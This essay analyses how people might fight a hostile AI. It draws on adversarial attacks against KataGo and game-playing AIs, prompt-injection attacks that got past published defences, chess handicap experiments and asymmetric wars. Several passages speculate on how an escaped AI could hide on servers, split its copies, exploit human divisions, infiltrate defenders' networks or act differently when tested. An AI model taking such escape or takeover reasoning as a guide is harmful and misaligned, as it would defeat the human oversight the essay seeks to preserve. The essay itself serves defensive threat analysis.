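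Each repair in the first defence led to another attack. By May 2023, KataGo had become almost immune to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. By the end of the year, Tseng and colleagues had a ring attack that won 65% of the time at the same number of visits, and a new "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids it. This saves a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost, and KataGo can lose the game as a result. KataGo's developers added both attacks to its training. The ring attack's success rate fell to 3% and the gift attack's to zero, but a new ring attack then won 75% of games.

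In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu explains why the repairs don't last. Rings come in a huge number of varieties, with different sizes, interior spaces and surrounding groups. KataGo learns to handle the ones in its training without learning the general principle. A person who understands one ring attack can usually defend against all of them.

The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues also mention a 2024 program that combined the two kinds of network. It was more robust than ordinary programs but still misjudged some ring positions.

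### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Video games are closer to war than Go is, because players act at the same time and can't see everything their opponents do. In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and an army and tries to destroy the other's base. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the company's program beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, winning all five games against each. MaNa then won an exhibition game against a new version of AlphaStar.

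The earlier versions of AlphaStar could see all of the visible map at once, while the new one had to move a camera around as people do. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) reports that the new version relied on a large army of a single type of unit, the Stalker. MaNa scouted carefully, noticed this and built a powerful army of Immortals, which are strong against Stalkers. DeepMind's internal tests had rated the new version almost as highly as the old ones, but it had trained for only seven days, and one game is weak evidence of a lasting flaw. In the first match, MaNa had faced a different version in each game, which made it hard to learn any one version's habits. An AI that could vary its behaviour like this would also be harder to exploit in a conflict.

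DeepMind also tried to find AlphaStar's weaknesses before people did. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a training league that included "exploiters", programs trained only to find flaws in the others. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official ladder and won 61 of its last 90 games. But it played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

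OpenAI let the public exploit the blind spots of OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2. In August 2018 it won a best-of-three match against strong players, but lost the last game after the audience deliberately chose bad characters for it (OpenAI, 2018). It also lost later that month at The International, the game's main tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* concluded that it needed more training and bug fixes. In 2019 it beat OG, the winners of that tournament, 2–0.

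OpenAI then opened the program to everyone for a few days, partly to see whether people could find exploits, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*. The program won 7,215 games and lost 42. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that one team beat it ten times in a row with the same strategy. The team avoided fighting the program's whole team together by attacking in several places at once. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this was almost certainly more than luck.

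The program's 99.4% win rate was accurate for the average opponent but was a poor guide to its chances against that team. GamesBeat notes that the public games added up to 10.7 years of play, about as much as the program got from 12 minutes of practice against itself. The program had therefore practised far more than its human opponents, but it hadn't learned to counter a strategy that one human team found within days.

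### Deceiving language-model agents

Today's most capable AI systems are built on language models, which can confuse their owner's instructions with other people's writing. An agent that reads emails or web pages receives both as a single stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the attacker doesn't need to be better than the agent at any of its tasks.

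Defences against prompt injection have failed in much the same way as KataGo's. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human trial and error, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of those defences had originally seemed to stop nearly every attack because their designers had tested them on a fixed set of attacks or weak ones.

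Newer models are somewhat harder to manipulate, and teams of models may be harder to mislead than single ones. But all these results are about agents that are trying to be helpful. A hostile AI would have stopped obeying people, so it might ignore a planted instruction from its former owner. It would still need information about the world, though, and people could feed it false reports, set traps or pretend to be one of its copies. It could protect itself by checking everything, but that would slow it down.

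### Would this work in a real conflict?

The political scientist Alex Weisiger expects that an AI's enemies in a war would find its blind spots. The Go results support this, but the researchers had a frozen copy of their opponent and could lose any number of games while looking for its flaw.

People might have a copy of a hostile AI, because its developer would normally keep one. They could test the copy millions of times, whereas the AI would have no copy of its human opponents. This could be one of humanity's biggest advantages. But the copy might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested, and the original might have changed itself after the copy was made. People might also struggle to simulate a war realistically enough to learn how the AI would fail in one.

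Lack of practice would be a bigger problem. Even after studying the ring attacks, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make one of the later ones work against KataGo. Another, which was easier to copy, worked on the third attempt. An attack that succeeds one time in 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, but only a 5% chance in a single attempt. People would do better with a flaw they could practise exploiting on a copy of the AI, or could test in small ways without revealing what they were doing.

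An AI might also learn from each attack. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues used an average of 568 days of chip time for each new attack and 31 for each repair. If both sides had used the same hardware and taken turns, the attacker would have had a working attack about 5% of the time. A hostile AI that could retrain itself this easily would leave people very little time to exploit each flaw they found.

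An AI could fix a flaw only if it survived the first attack and understood what had gone wrong. KataGo can lose a thousand games and then learn from them, but an AI that lost its only power supply couldn't. People should therefore save a flaw until exploiting it would be decisive, since using it earlier might only teach the AI to fix it. An AI with human allies, or with a different AI system to check its decisions, also might not fall for the same trick, since an amateur watching KataGo could almost always have told it how to avoid these defeats.

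Exploiting a flaw also has to do enough damage to change the result. In the one game that Pelrine lost on the Go server, the attack worked but the program was too far ahead. The gift attack had a similar difficulty, because the human had to keep KataGo's lead small enough for its mistakes to matter. An AI with a large lead might still win after a terrible mistake. The human side also needs some skill. According to the blog post on KataGo, most of its readers couldn't carry out the ring attack, because it requires good basic Go skills.

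People have exploitable flaws too. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa said he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. An AI could also exploit human reactions, and might learn how from records of millions of conversations. It could also adapt as it went along. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that learns from past hands against an opponent how to exploit that opponent's mistakes, while still playing soundly overall. But people differ from one another more than copies of an AI do, so a trick that fools one official may not fool the next, and those who recognise it can warn everyone else.

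AI developers usually try to fix the flaws they find, which also removes weaknesses that people could use if the AI turned against them. Leaving the flaws in place would be a poor alternative because criminals could exploit them every day, while people would need them only in a war that might never happen. Developers might do better to keep old copies of their systems and study how they fail, so that people would already know where to look for the next flaw.

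## Chess handicap games and how far skill offsets weaker forces

An AI with no blind spot worth exploiting could still lose to opponents who had far more to fight with. Chess offers a way to measure how much more they would need. When players differ greatly in skill, they can even up the game with material odds, meaning that the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Chess ratings measure the difference in skill. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average, this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

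1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 76% against their opponent, counting a draw as half a win, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score 91%. Masters are rated about 2,200, and the best human is rated around 2,850.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described playing the program Stockfish 14 at several handicaps. Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3,549 and titotal about 1,100, so the formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. The table uses the traditional piece values: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn.

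| Stockfish plays without | titotal's extra material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | Lost only one game in ten |
| Two bishops | 18% | Won about half |
| A rook | 15% | Won one game in about 50 |
| A knight | 8% | Lost every game |

titotal avoided obvious blunders and traded pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, that became 27 against 18, so a 30% lead grew to 50%. Trades also left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

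An extra rook was much less useful than two extra bishops, although it is worth only one point less. A rook usually spends the opening stuck in a corner, so titotal at first played Stockfish with roughly equal forces. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. For the same reason, an army that takes months to mobilise might be worth less than its size suggests.

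titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of such a fight hardly matter because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal's reply was that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen. This does refute the claim that greater skill always wins. titotal accepts that it tells us very little about how large an advantage would be the equivalent of a queen in a war.

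The experiment also made skill look weaker than it is. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, almost every move loses against perfect play, so its ranking of moves does little to favor the ones a human would find hardest to answer. titotal suspected this and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish by setting traps suited to a weak player.

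### Programs trained for handicap games

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program built by volunteers and based on the ideas in Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2023) introduced a version that starts each game without one of its knights. Its search assumed that the human was rated 2,800 and the program 3,300. The grandmaster David Navara still beat it in March 2024, winning six games, losing two and drawing two.

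The developers then trained a network on games in which a strong program, missing a piece, played against a program that imitated strong humans. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap programs on home computers, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that training such a network takes between 100,000 and 500,000 games, starting from an ordinary Leela network.

Leela's results improved quickly. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. The new version won 14 games, drew two and lost two. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won three games and lost ten against grandmasters at the same handicap and speed. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that in December 2024 Awonder Liang, whose rating was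 almost the same as Navara's, won one game, drew seven and lost six. Navara had scored 70% and Liang scored 32%, a difference equivalent to nearly 280 rating points, though the matches were short.

In May 2025 LeelaKnightOdds beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in blitz games (The Spectator, *Man and machine*, 2025). Each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Nakamura won the first game and drew two others. Kaufman writes in a forum discussion, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025), that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

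*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura also lost a blitz match in which Leela started without a rook. The score was 9.5 to 4.5, although he had the first move in eight of the 14 games. By December 2025, LeelaRookOdds had won 39 blitz games, drawn 11 and lost nine against all identified top-50 grandmasters.

### Why the programs do so well

Part of the method is the reverse of titotal's. A side with less material should avoid even trades, because each trade makes the opponent's advantage proportionally larger. Kaufman points out that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

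Overcoming a handicap also depends on knowing the opponent. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade, a move that an equally strong program would probably punish. Leela also steers games into strange pawn formations that few humans have studied.

Originally, Leela's handicap play improved with longer searches up to a point, then got worse. Its usual search concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so the longer it searches, the better it assumes the opponent will play. It then rates a trap that would catch most humans as a simple mistake. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a fix in which the program examines the opponent's replies a set number of times, then stops revising how likely each one is.

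Suppose it examines a position ten times, and the opponent chooses the right reply in six of them and a blunder in four. However much longer it searches, it will go on assuming a 40% chance of the blunder. If the trap costs a tenth of a pawn against the right reply but wins a knight, worth three pawns, against the blunder, its expected gain is

0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 3 = 1.14 pawns

so the program plays it. The table shows how often each kind of search won against a fixed opponent when Leela started without a queen.

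| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

When both methods searched 20,000 positions a move, the second won more than three times as often. Leela gained this much without becoming better at ordinary chess. The improvement against humans online was smaller, at around 150 rating points. Deep Blue had used search to make up for poor judgement of positions, but here Leela could benefit from a lot of extra search only once it had a realistic model of its opponent.

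People have found a mild weakness in this style of play. In the same discussion as Kaufman's report, Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with an online rating of about 2,080, describes drawing five of 14 blitz games against LeelaRookOdds and losing the rest. In the draws whose moves he posted, both sides locked their pawns together and Restrepo moved a knight or his king back and forth until the game ended by repetition. His result is poor for someone with an extra rook, though Nakamura, who was trying to win, lost half his games at the same handicap.

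### How much skill a piece is worth

Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated about 2,475, played the programs at several handicaps with ten minutes a game plus three seconds a move, so his results are unusually useful for comparing handicaps (Kaufman 2024, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). The last column converts each score into an advantage or disadvantage in rating points, using the rating formula.

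| Benjamin's head start | His score | Equivalent rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 94% | +480 |
| Rook and first move | 43% | −50 |
| Rook | 28% | −165 |
| Knight | 10% | −375 |

Having a rook instead of a knight was worth about 210 rating points to Benjamin, and having a queen instead of a rook added about another 640. Kaufman now values a knight at 3 pawns at the start of a game, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. On that scale, each extra pawn's worth of material offset a difference of 160 to 210 rating points.

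Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) gives a much lower rate, about 70 rating points for each point of material. That estimate covers handicaps as large as a queen and two rooks, which are meant for weaker players, and Kaufman has long argued that material is worth less to weaker players. In a passage titotal quotes, Kaufman says an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to someone near international master level (a rating of about 2,400), perhaps 600 to an 1,800-rated player and only 50 to an average eight-year-old. A child soon gives the knight away by accident, which is also why titotal's father could win without a queen when titotal was a child.

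How much material skill can offset therefore depends on whether the side with more material can use it, and on how well the other side understands its opponent. Nobody could have predicted Leela's results from titotal's, in which a player rated 1,100 who had an extra queen easily beat Stockfish. By the end of 2025, Kaufman thought a player would need to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz against a Leela program missing its queen.

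### What time to think is worth

The Leela programs play quickly whatever the time limit, so a longer game mostly helps the human. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the strictest test of this. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players competed for prize money under conditions that ruled out cheating, with 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. In 31 games at rook odds, the program won 18, drew eight and lost five. It ran on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once.

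The humans who played at rook odds had an average rating of 2,166, and the program performed like a player rated 2,321. The humans needed to play almost perfectly to beat it. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, on a measure based on Stockfish's analysis, and some with an accuracy above 90% lost. Two players, including the highest-rated participant, tried knight odds, and both lost.

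Kaufman used the event to estimate the rating a player needs to break even in slow games.

| Leela plays without | Rating needed to break even |
|---|---|
| A knight | About 2,600 (a strong grandmaster) |
| A rook | About 2,400 (an international master) |
| Two knights | About 2,000 |

The two-knight estimate is the least reliable. Kaufman set it higher than the result of the five games played at that handicap because he thought several opponents were juniors who were better than their ratings suggested.

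In blitz against the top-50 grandmasters, LeelaRookOdds had performed like a player rated 2,909. The drop to 2,321 in Jerusalem suggests that extra time was worth nearly 600 rating points to the humans. At the rate from Benjamin's games, that is roughly three or four pawns, so the extra time helped about as much as an extra knight or rook. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because most of the rook-odds players in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23 and may have been stronger than their ratings, which would make the program's slow games look worse than they were.

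Even one extra second a move can affect the results of handicap games. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games against a program that gave up its queen in return for one of the human's knights. With three minutes a game, the program scored more than 86% over the first 300 games. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move, and the program's performance fell by more than 100 rating points. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, which helps explain why the extra seconds were so useful. Some of the fall may also have come from practice, because most people played the slower games after the faster ones. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong lost more games than he won on the first day but went on to win the prize with a score of 20 to 14.

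In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that blitz games prove nothing because people make simple oversights at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the programs' ratings would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that longer prize games would be harder to organise and would make cheating harder to detect. Whittington's point is a good one for chess, but blitz may be the better comparison for a conflict with AI, because a fast attack could force people to decide before they have time to think.

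### Selection effects in the online games

By December 2025 the handicap programs had played more than a million games online, but people chose whether to play and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who start winning regularly tend to leave or choose a smaller head start, while losing players find the challenge interesting and keep playing. If so, the results overstate the program's strength. People may also copy its fast pace and play worse than usual. Because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available, they may resign positions they could have saved, as Nakamura apparently did in some games.

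A single enthusiast can also distort the figures. One person played more than a thousand games at one of the larger handicaps, which caused a spike in the results for that rating group. The games in Jerusalem avoided most of these problems because they had a fixed schedule and money at stake, and the program still did well. So selection probably exaggerates the programs' success but doesn't account for all of it.

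### What carries over to a conflict

People can't safely use an AI's past results to estimate how large an advantage they would need against it in a conflict. In chess, the advantage humans needed grew by several pieces within about two years, largely because programs learned what mistakes humans make. Ordinary tests of ability might miss a similar change in a more dangerous field, because they measure how well an AI does a task, not how well it predicts its human opponents.

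Leela learned this from hundreds of thousands of practice games against programs that imitate human players. The chess results are therefore a better guide to single skills that an AI can rehearse, such as breaking into software, than to a whole campaign against a government. A program that studied one person's past mistakes could presumably set better traps for that person than Leela, which learned from many people's games.

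For people with more resources than an AI, the advice from chess would be to keep the conflict simple and slow it down. They might disconnect systems they don't need or refuse complicated negotiations. But unlike chess players, who can gain pieces only by promoting pawns, both sides in a war can add resources, so delay helps whichever side is growing faster. It could give people time to repair their networks and retrain staff, or give the AI time to acquire more computers.

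Both chess players can also see the whole board, and the game has no secrecy, betrayal or new technology, all of which titotal thinks would favour the more intelligent side. But an AI might face a much larger material disadvantage than the players in titotal's games, where the largest head start was 30% more material. An AI that people discovered early might have only a few servers against every army in the world, and would still depend on people for its electricity.

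Kaufman's challenge also barred the human players from using other chess programs, and he excluded weaker players partly because they could hardly win without such help. An amateur who started a knight ahead and copied an ordinary program's moves would presumably beat LeelaKnightOdds. Likewise, titotal concludes that in a conflict, people working with a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a more intelligent one.

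Leela plays every piece it has at a superhuman level. An AI with uneven abilities could be short of resources and also bad at using some of the resources it had, as if it had lost a rook and didn't know how to move its knights. It would need a much larger advantage in its best skills to do as well as Leela. But it might not need to win outright. Leela often accepts a draw when it is still behind, and a stalemate might be enough for an AI that only wanted to survive.

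## What wars between unequal sides show

Wars show how much a side's strengths help when its opponent can try to avoid them. Unlike a chess player, who has to accept the position on the board, a country facing a stronger army can refuse to fight the kind of battle that army is good at.

### How often the weaker side wins

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of about 170 unequal wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He counted a war as unequal if the stronger side's figure was at least five times the weaker side's, even after he halved the stronger side's figure because a big power usually has commitments elsewhere.

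The sides were often less unequal than this suggests. Because the measure multiplies two quantities, a country with slightly more than three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent has ten times the power, enough to qualify. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That makes sense when the weaker side only needs to survive, but it raises the weaker side's win rate.

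Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army, while an indirect strategy tries to destroy its willingness to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side's is attacking civilians, which he calls barbarism.

| Strategies | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Average length |
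|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct or both indirect | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| One direct, one indirect | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

Wars with opposite strategies were rare, though. Arreguín-Toft's percentages for each half-century imply that there were about 22, and that weaker sides won about 14 of them. Weaker sides also won about 35 of the other wars, so most of their victories came in wars that they should have lost according to the theory.

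Countries also did not choose their strategies at random. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to feed and inform them, and a side with both might have done well even with a different strategy. Arreguín-Toft accepts that his figures show only a correlation, and looks at Vietnam for signs of a cause. By his measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam. American forces usually destroyed the North's regular units in pitched battles. The North's leaders studied those defeats and moved more of their resources into the guerrilla war. American firepower killed many civilians in that war, which slowly turned against the United States even though the two sides' relative power had hardly changed.

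How well an AI with uneven abilities did would depend a lot on who chose the kind of fighting. The AI in the earlier battlefield example was strong at hacking and persuasion but weak at repair. If a single battlefield decided the war, that AI would win 69% of the time if it chose one of its strong battlefields and 20% of the time if people chose its weak one.

People might not be free to choose what kind of conflict they fight. Arreguín-Toft points out that an army's equipment and training suit one kind of war, so it can't easily switch to another. A society that depends on computers would have similar trouble avoiding a contest over computer networks. A stronger side can also remove its opponent's hiding places. In the Caucasus, Russian columns kept losing men to Chechen fighters who struck from the forest and disappeared. The Russians cut down thousands of trees until they could bring up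 heavy artillery, and by 1859 they had destroyed the mountain forts. If an AI were hiding on rented servers, the equivalent would be governments requiring every hosting company to check its customers.

### Why overall power predicts so little

Most research on war uses a measure called the Composite Indicator of National Capability. According to a textbook chapter, *The Balance of Power and War*, it is based on a country's share of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. To compare two countries, researchers typically divide one country's score by the sum of both, which gives the capability ratio.

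Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicted the outcomes of military disputes hardly better than guessing. They then applied machine-learning methods to the underlying data, treating each of the six components as a separate predictor. The resulting measure improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the ratio did, but this may still leave a lot unexplained.

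Averaging the six shares loses information about a country's strengths and weaknesses. The table shows two invented countries.

| Share of world total | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 2% | 12% |
| Military personnel | 8% | 3% |
| Iron and steel | 1% | 6% |
| Energy use | 3% | 6% |
| Population | 12% | 1.5% |
| Urban population | 4% | 1.5% |
| Average | 5% | 5% |

These countries are equal by the capability ratio, but few generals would expect an even fight. Any single index of an AI's capability has the same fault. Carroll and Kenkel could estimate how much each component mattered because they had a long record of disputes between states. No such record exists for conflicts between people and AI, so even with a complete list of an AI's abilities, we would have no tested way to combine them.

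The textbook chapter treats the choice of measure as less of a problem, because the main measures are strongly correlated. But it covers who starts conflicts, and two measures can agree about most pairs of countries while disagreeing about the close or lopsided cases that matter here. It also gives a good reason to be cautious about all such research. Stronger countries seem more likely to start a conflict when the analysis tracks which country started each one, but unequal pairs seem less likely to fight when it looks only at whether a pair came into conflict. Both results are statistically significant, but both effects are too small to matter much in practice.

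The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that the usual measures of power fail because they count gross resources. A country can't use all its output in a war, since it has to feed, govern and protect its people first. Suppose country A has 100 million people who each produce $1,000 a year, and country B has 10 million who each produce $8,000. A's economy is 25% larger. But if each person needs $700 a year to live, A has $30 billion left over and B has $73 billion. Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying a country's total output by its output per person, which puts B ahead by 6.4 to 1. He found that this measure identified winners more often than gross measures did. The difference between gross and net resources helps explain how Britain could defeat China in the nineteenth century although China's economy was larger for much of that time.

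An AI's total number of copies also includes those it needs for work outside the conflict. Suppose a hostile AI runs 100,000 copies, but 60,000 have to earn money for the servers and 25,000 check the others' work and keep the operation secret. That leaves 15,000 for the conflict. An AI with serious weaknesses would probably need more copies for checking, so counting all its copies could greatly overstate its strength.

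Humanity's net strength is also far below its gross strength, but it can grow. Countries now spend about 2.5% of the world's output on their armed forces, while the United States spent nearly 40% of its own output at the height of the Second World War. People could increase their effort many times over if they agreed that they were in danger, though the United States took several years to make such an increase.

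### Technology and the skill to use it

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle examines why armies with better weapons sometimes win easily and sometimes hardly advance. He argues that firepower became so deadly by the First World War that armies had to learn a difficult set of methods to survive it. Attackers spread out, use cover, move in small groups and use artillery to force defenders to take cover. Defenders hide, set up positions one behind another and hold troops in reserve. Armies that use all these methods are fairly safe even from much better weapons, but each new generation of weapons makes other armies more vulnerable.

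Three of Biddle's cases show the pattern. In March 1918 the German army had hardly any tanks, but it used the new methods against a badly arranged British defence and advanced about 40 miles. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks after a huge air bombardment. They met a deep German defence, lost several hundred tanks and advanced about seven miles. In 1991 the American-led coalition, which had better weapons and better-trained soldiers, defeated Iraq and lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Many Iraqi units had dug their positions carelessly, and the coalition's new gunsights let its tanks take full advantage of these mistakes.

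If Biddle is right, technology and skill multiply each other's effects, so an AI with a great technical advantage might achieve little against careful opponents and win overwhelmingly against careless ones. We couldn't predict which from tests of the AI alone. By the same argument, an AI that neglected some basic precaution, such as keeping its copies on separate power supplies, could suffer far more from a moderately skilled attack than its average ability would suggest.

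The German attack of 1918 also shows that a brilliant operation can fail to decide a war. The troops outran their supplies, the Allies brought up reserves, and Germany lost the war eight months later.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that small forces with a moderate advantage have taken over before. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. They had better weapons, armour and ships, and more experience of such conquests, but they weren't centuries ahead in everything. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might not need an overwhelming technological lead either.

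| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conquest | Aztec Empire, 1519–21 | Inca Empire, from 1532 | Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, 1507–15 |
| European force | About 500 at first | 168 when he captured the emperor | About 1,200 at Malacca |
| Local help | Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs | Losers of an Inca civil war and subject peoples | A Hindu privateer at Goa, Chinese merchants at Malacca |
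| Worst setback | Lost the capital and perhaps half his Spaniards in 1520 | Ten-month siege of Cusco, 1536–37 | Lost Goa for six months and failed to take Aden |

The small number of Europeans who conquered the Aztec Empire gives a misleading picture of how they won. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, who did most of the fighting and carried most of the food. Smallpox had reached the city the previous autumn and killed a large part of its population, including the new emperor.

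Pizarro arrived just after two brothers had fought a civil war for the Inca throne. Their father had died a few years earlier, probably in an epidemic, although historians disagree about whether it was smallpox. The winner, Atahualpa, came to meet the Spaniards with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants, and Pizarro captured him in an ambush.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes Spanish success mainly to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. He thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. This suggests that superior weapons were necessary but far from sufficient.

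Albuquerque's case is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, because disease did nothing to help the Portuguese in Asia and killed many of them. Their one great strength, their ships and guns, let them take ports, keep some lasting bases, and make merchants buy passes to sail. But Albuquerque's attack on Aden in 1513 failed after the ladders broke under the soldiers' weight. The Portuguese also didn't conquer the large states inland, where their ships were no use, and most of Asia stayed under its own rulers.

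The importance of local allies doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because the Spaniards, rather than their allies, ended up ruling Mexico and Peru. The conquistadors were in some ways a good model of an opponent with uneven abilities. They couldn't speak the local languages, didn't know the country and couldn't feed themselves, so they got other people to interpret for them, guide them and feed them. Tlaxcala's leaders helped because they wanted to defeat an old enemy, and they could reasonably have thought that a few hundred foreigners would be easy to manage afterwards. A government might make the same calculation about using a hostile AI against a rival.

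An AI would find plenty of divisions among people to exploit. But the conquistadors also had a home their enemies couldn't reach, and an AI probably wouldn't, because people can reach every data centre it uses. The Aztecs had no way to attack Seville. Ships kept bringing soldiers, horses and gunpowder from Europe and the Caribbean, and Cortés gained several hundred men from an expedition sent to arrest him.

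The advantage of surprise also wore off. By 1536 Inca commanders had learned to trap Spanish columns in narrow valleys and roll boulders onto them. They destroyed several columns this way but failed to retake Cusco, and the last independent Inca ruler held out until 1572. The Mapuche in southern Chile had longer to adapt. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had looked after horses for the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and later led the forces that killed Valdivia in 1553. The Mapuche went on to raise their own cavalry, drove out the Spanish settlers around 1600 and remained independent until the 1880s.

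Kokotajlo's choice of three famous successes also creates a selection effect. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with more than 600, and the expedition spent four years crossing the American south-east. About half of them died, including de Soto, and the rest left without founding a colony. The successes show that a small force with narrow advantages can overthrow an empire, but not how often an attempt would work.

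### Would a perfect strategist win?

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. Weisiger considers a country using advanced AI against other countries, and some of the arguments change when the AI acts for itself.

The first argument is that enemies learn to be unpredictable. If they vary their plans at random, no strategy can guarantee a win against them. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on Allied generals misjudging where the main attack would come. If the generals had moved their forces to the Ardennes sooner, they could have surrounded the attackers. According to Weisiger, an AI might have found the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed.

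This is right about any one battle, but a small advantage adds up over many. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning each battle, and the battles are independent and equally important. It would have about an 85% chance of winning most of 25 battles. The argument therefore works best against an AI that must win every battle to survive, since its chance of winning even five in a row would be only about 8%. A newly escaped AI with a few servers would be closer to that position.

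Weisiger also doubts that intelligence can overcome a well-prepared defence. Modern armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, as Biddle describes, so even the best plan of attack would bring heavy losses. Weisiger expects advanced AI to be much better than people at finding weaknesses in computer systems, but notes that Russia has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine and hasn't disabled the country. Important systems are often physically separate from other networks, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AI to reach them.

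Stuxnet did reach Iranian machines that had no internet connection, probably on USB sticks that people carried in. But that took years of preparation, and the attackers had time to wait, so it supports Weisiger's claim that there is no reliable method of reaching such machines. The bigger difficulty is that a prepared defence is designed to stop attacks from outside. A hostile AI might already be running the defenders' networks or writing their software when the conflict began, and the defenders would then have to search their own systems for it.

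Two of Weisiger's other points apply even more strongly to an AI acting alone. Each innovation in Ukraine has led to a countermeasure, from jamming to simple nets that catch drones. Anything that gives one side a big advantage also becomes the other's main target, so an army that relies on it must keep replacing what it loses. A country has factories for this, but a hostile AI would have to buy, steal or build them, and then defend them. Countermeasures take time to develop, however, and might come too late if an AI improved faster than people could respond or finished its attack within days.

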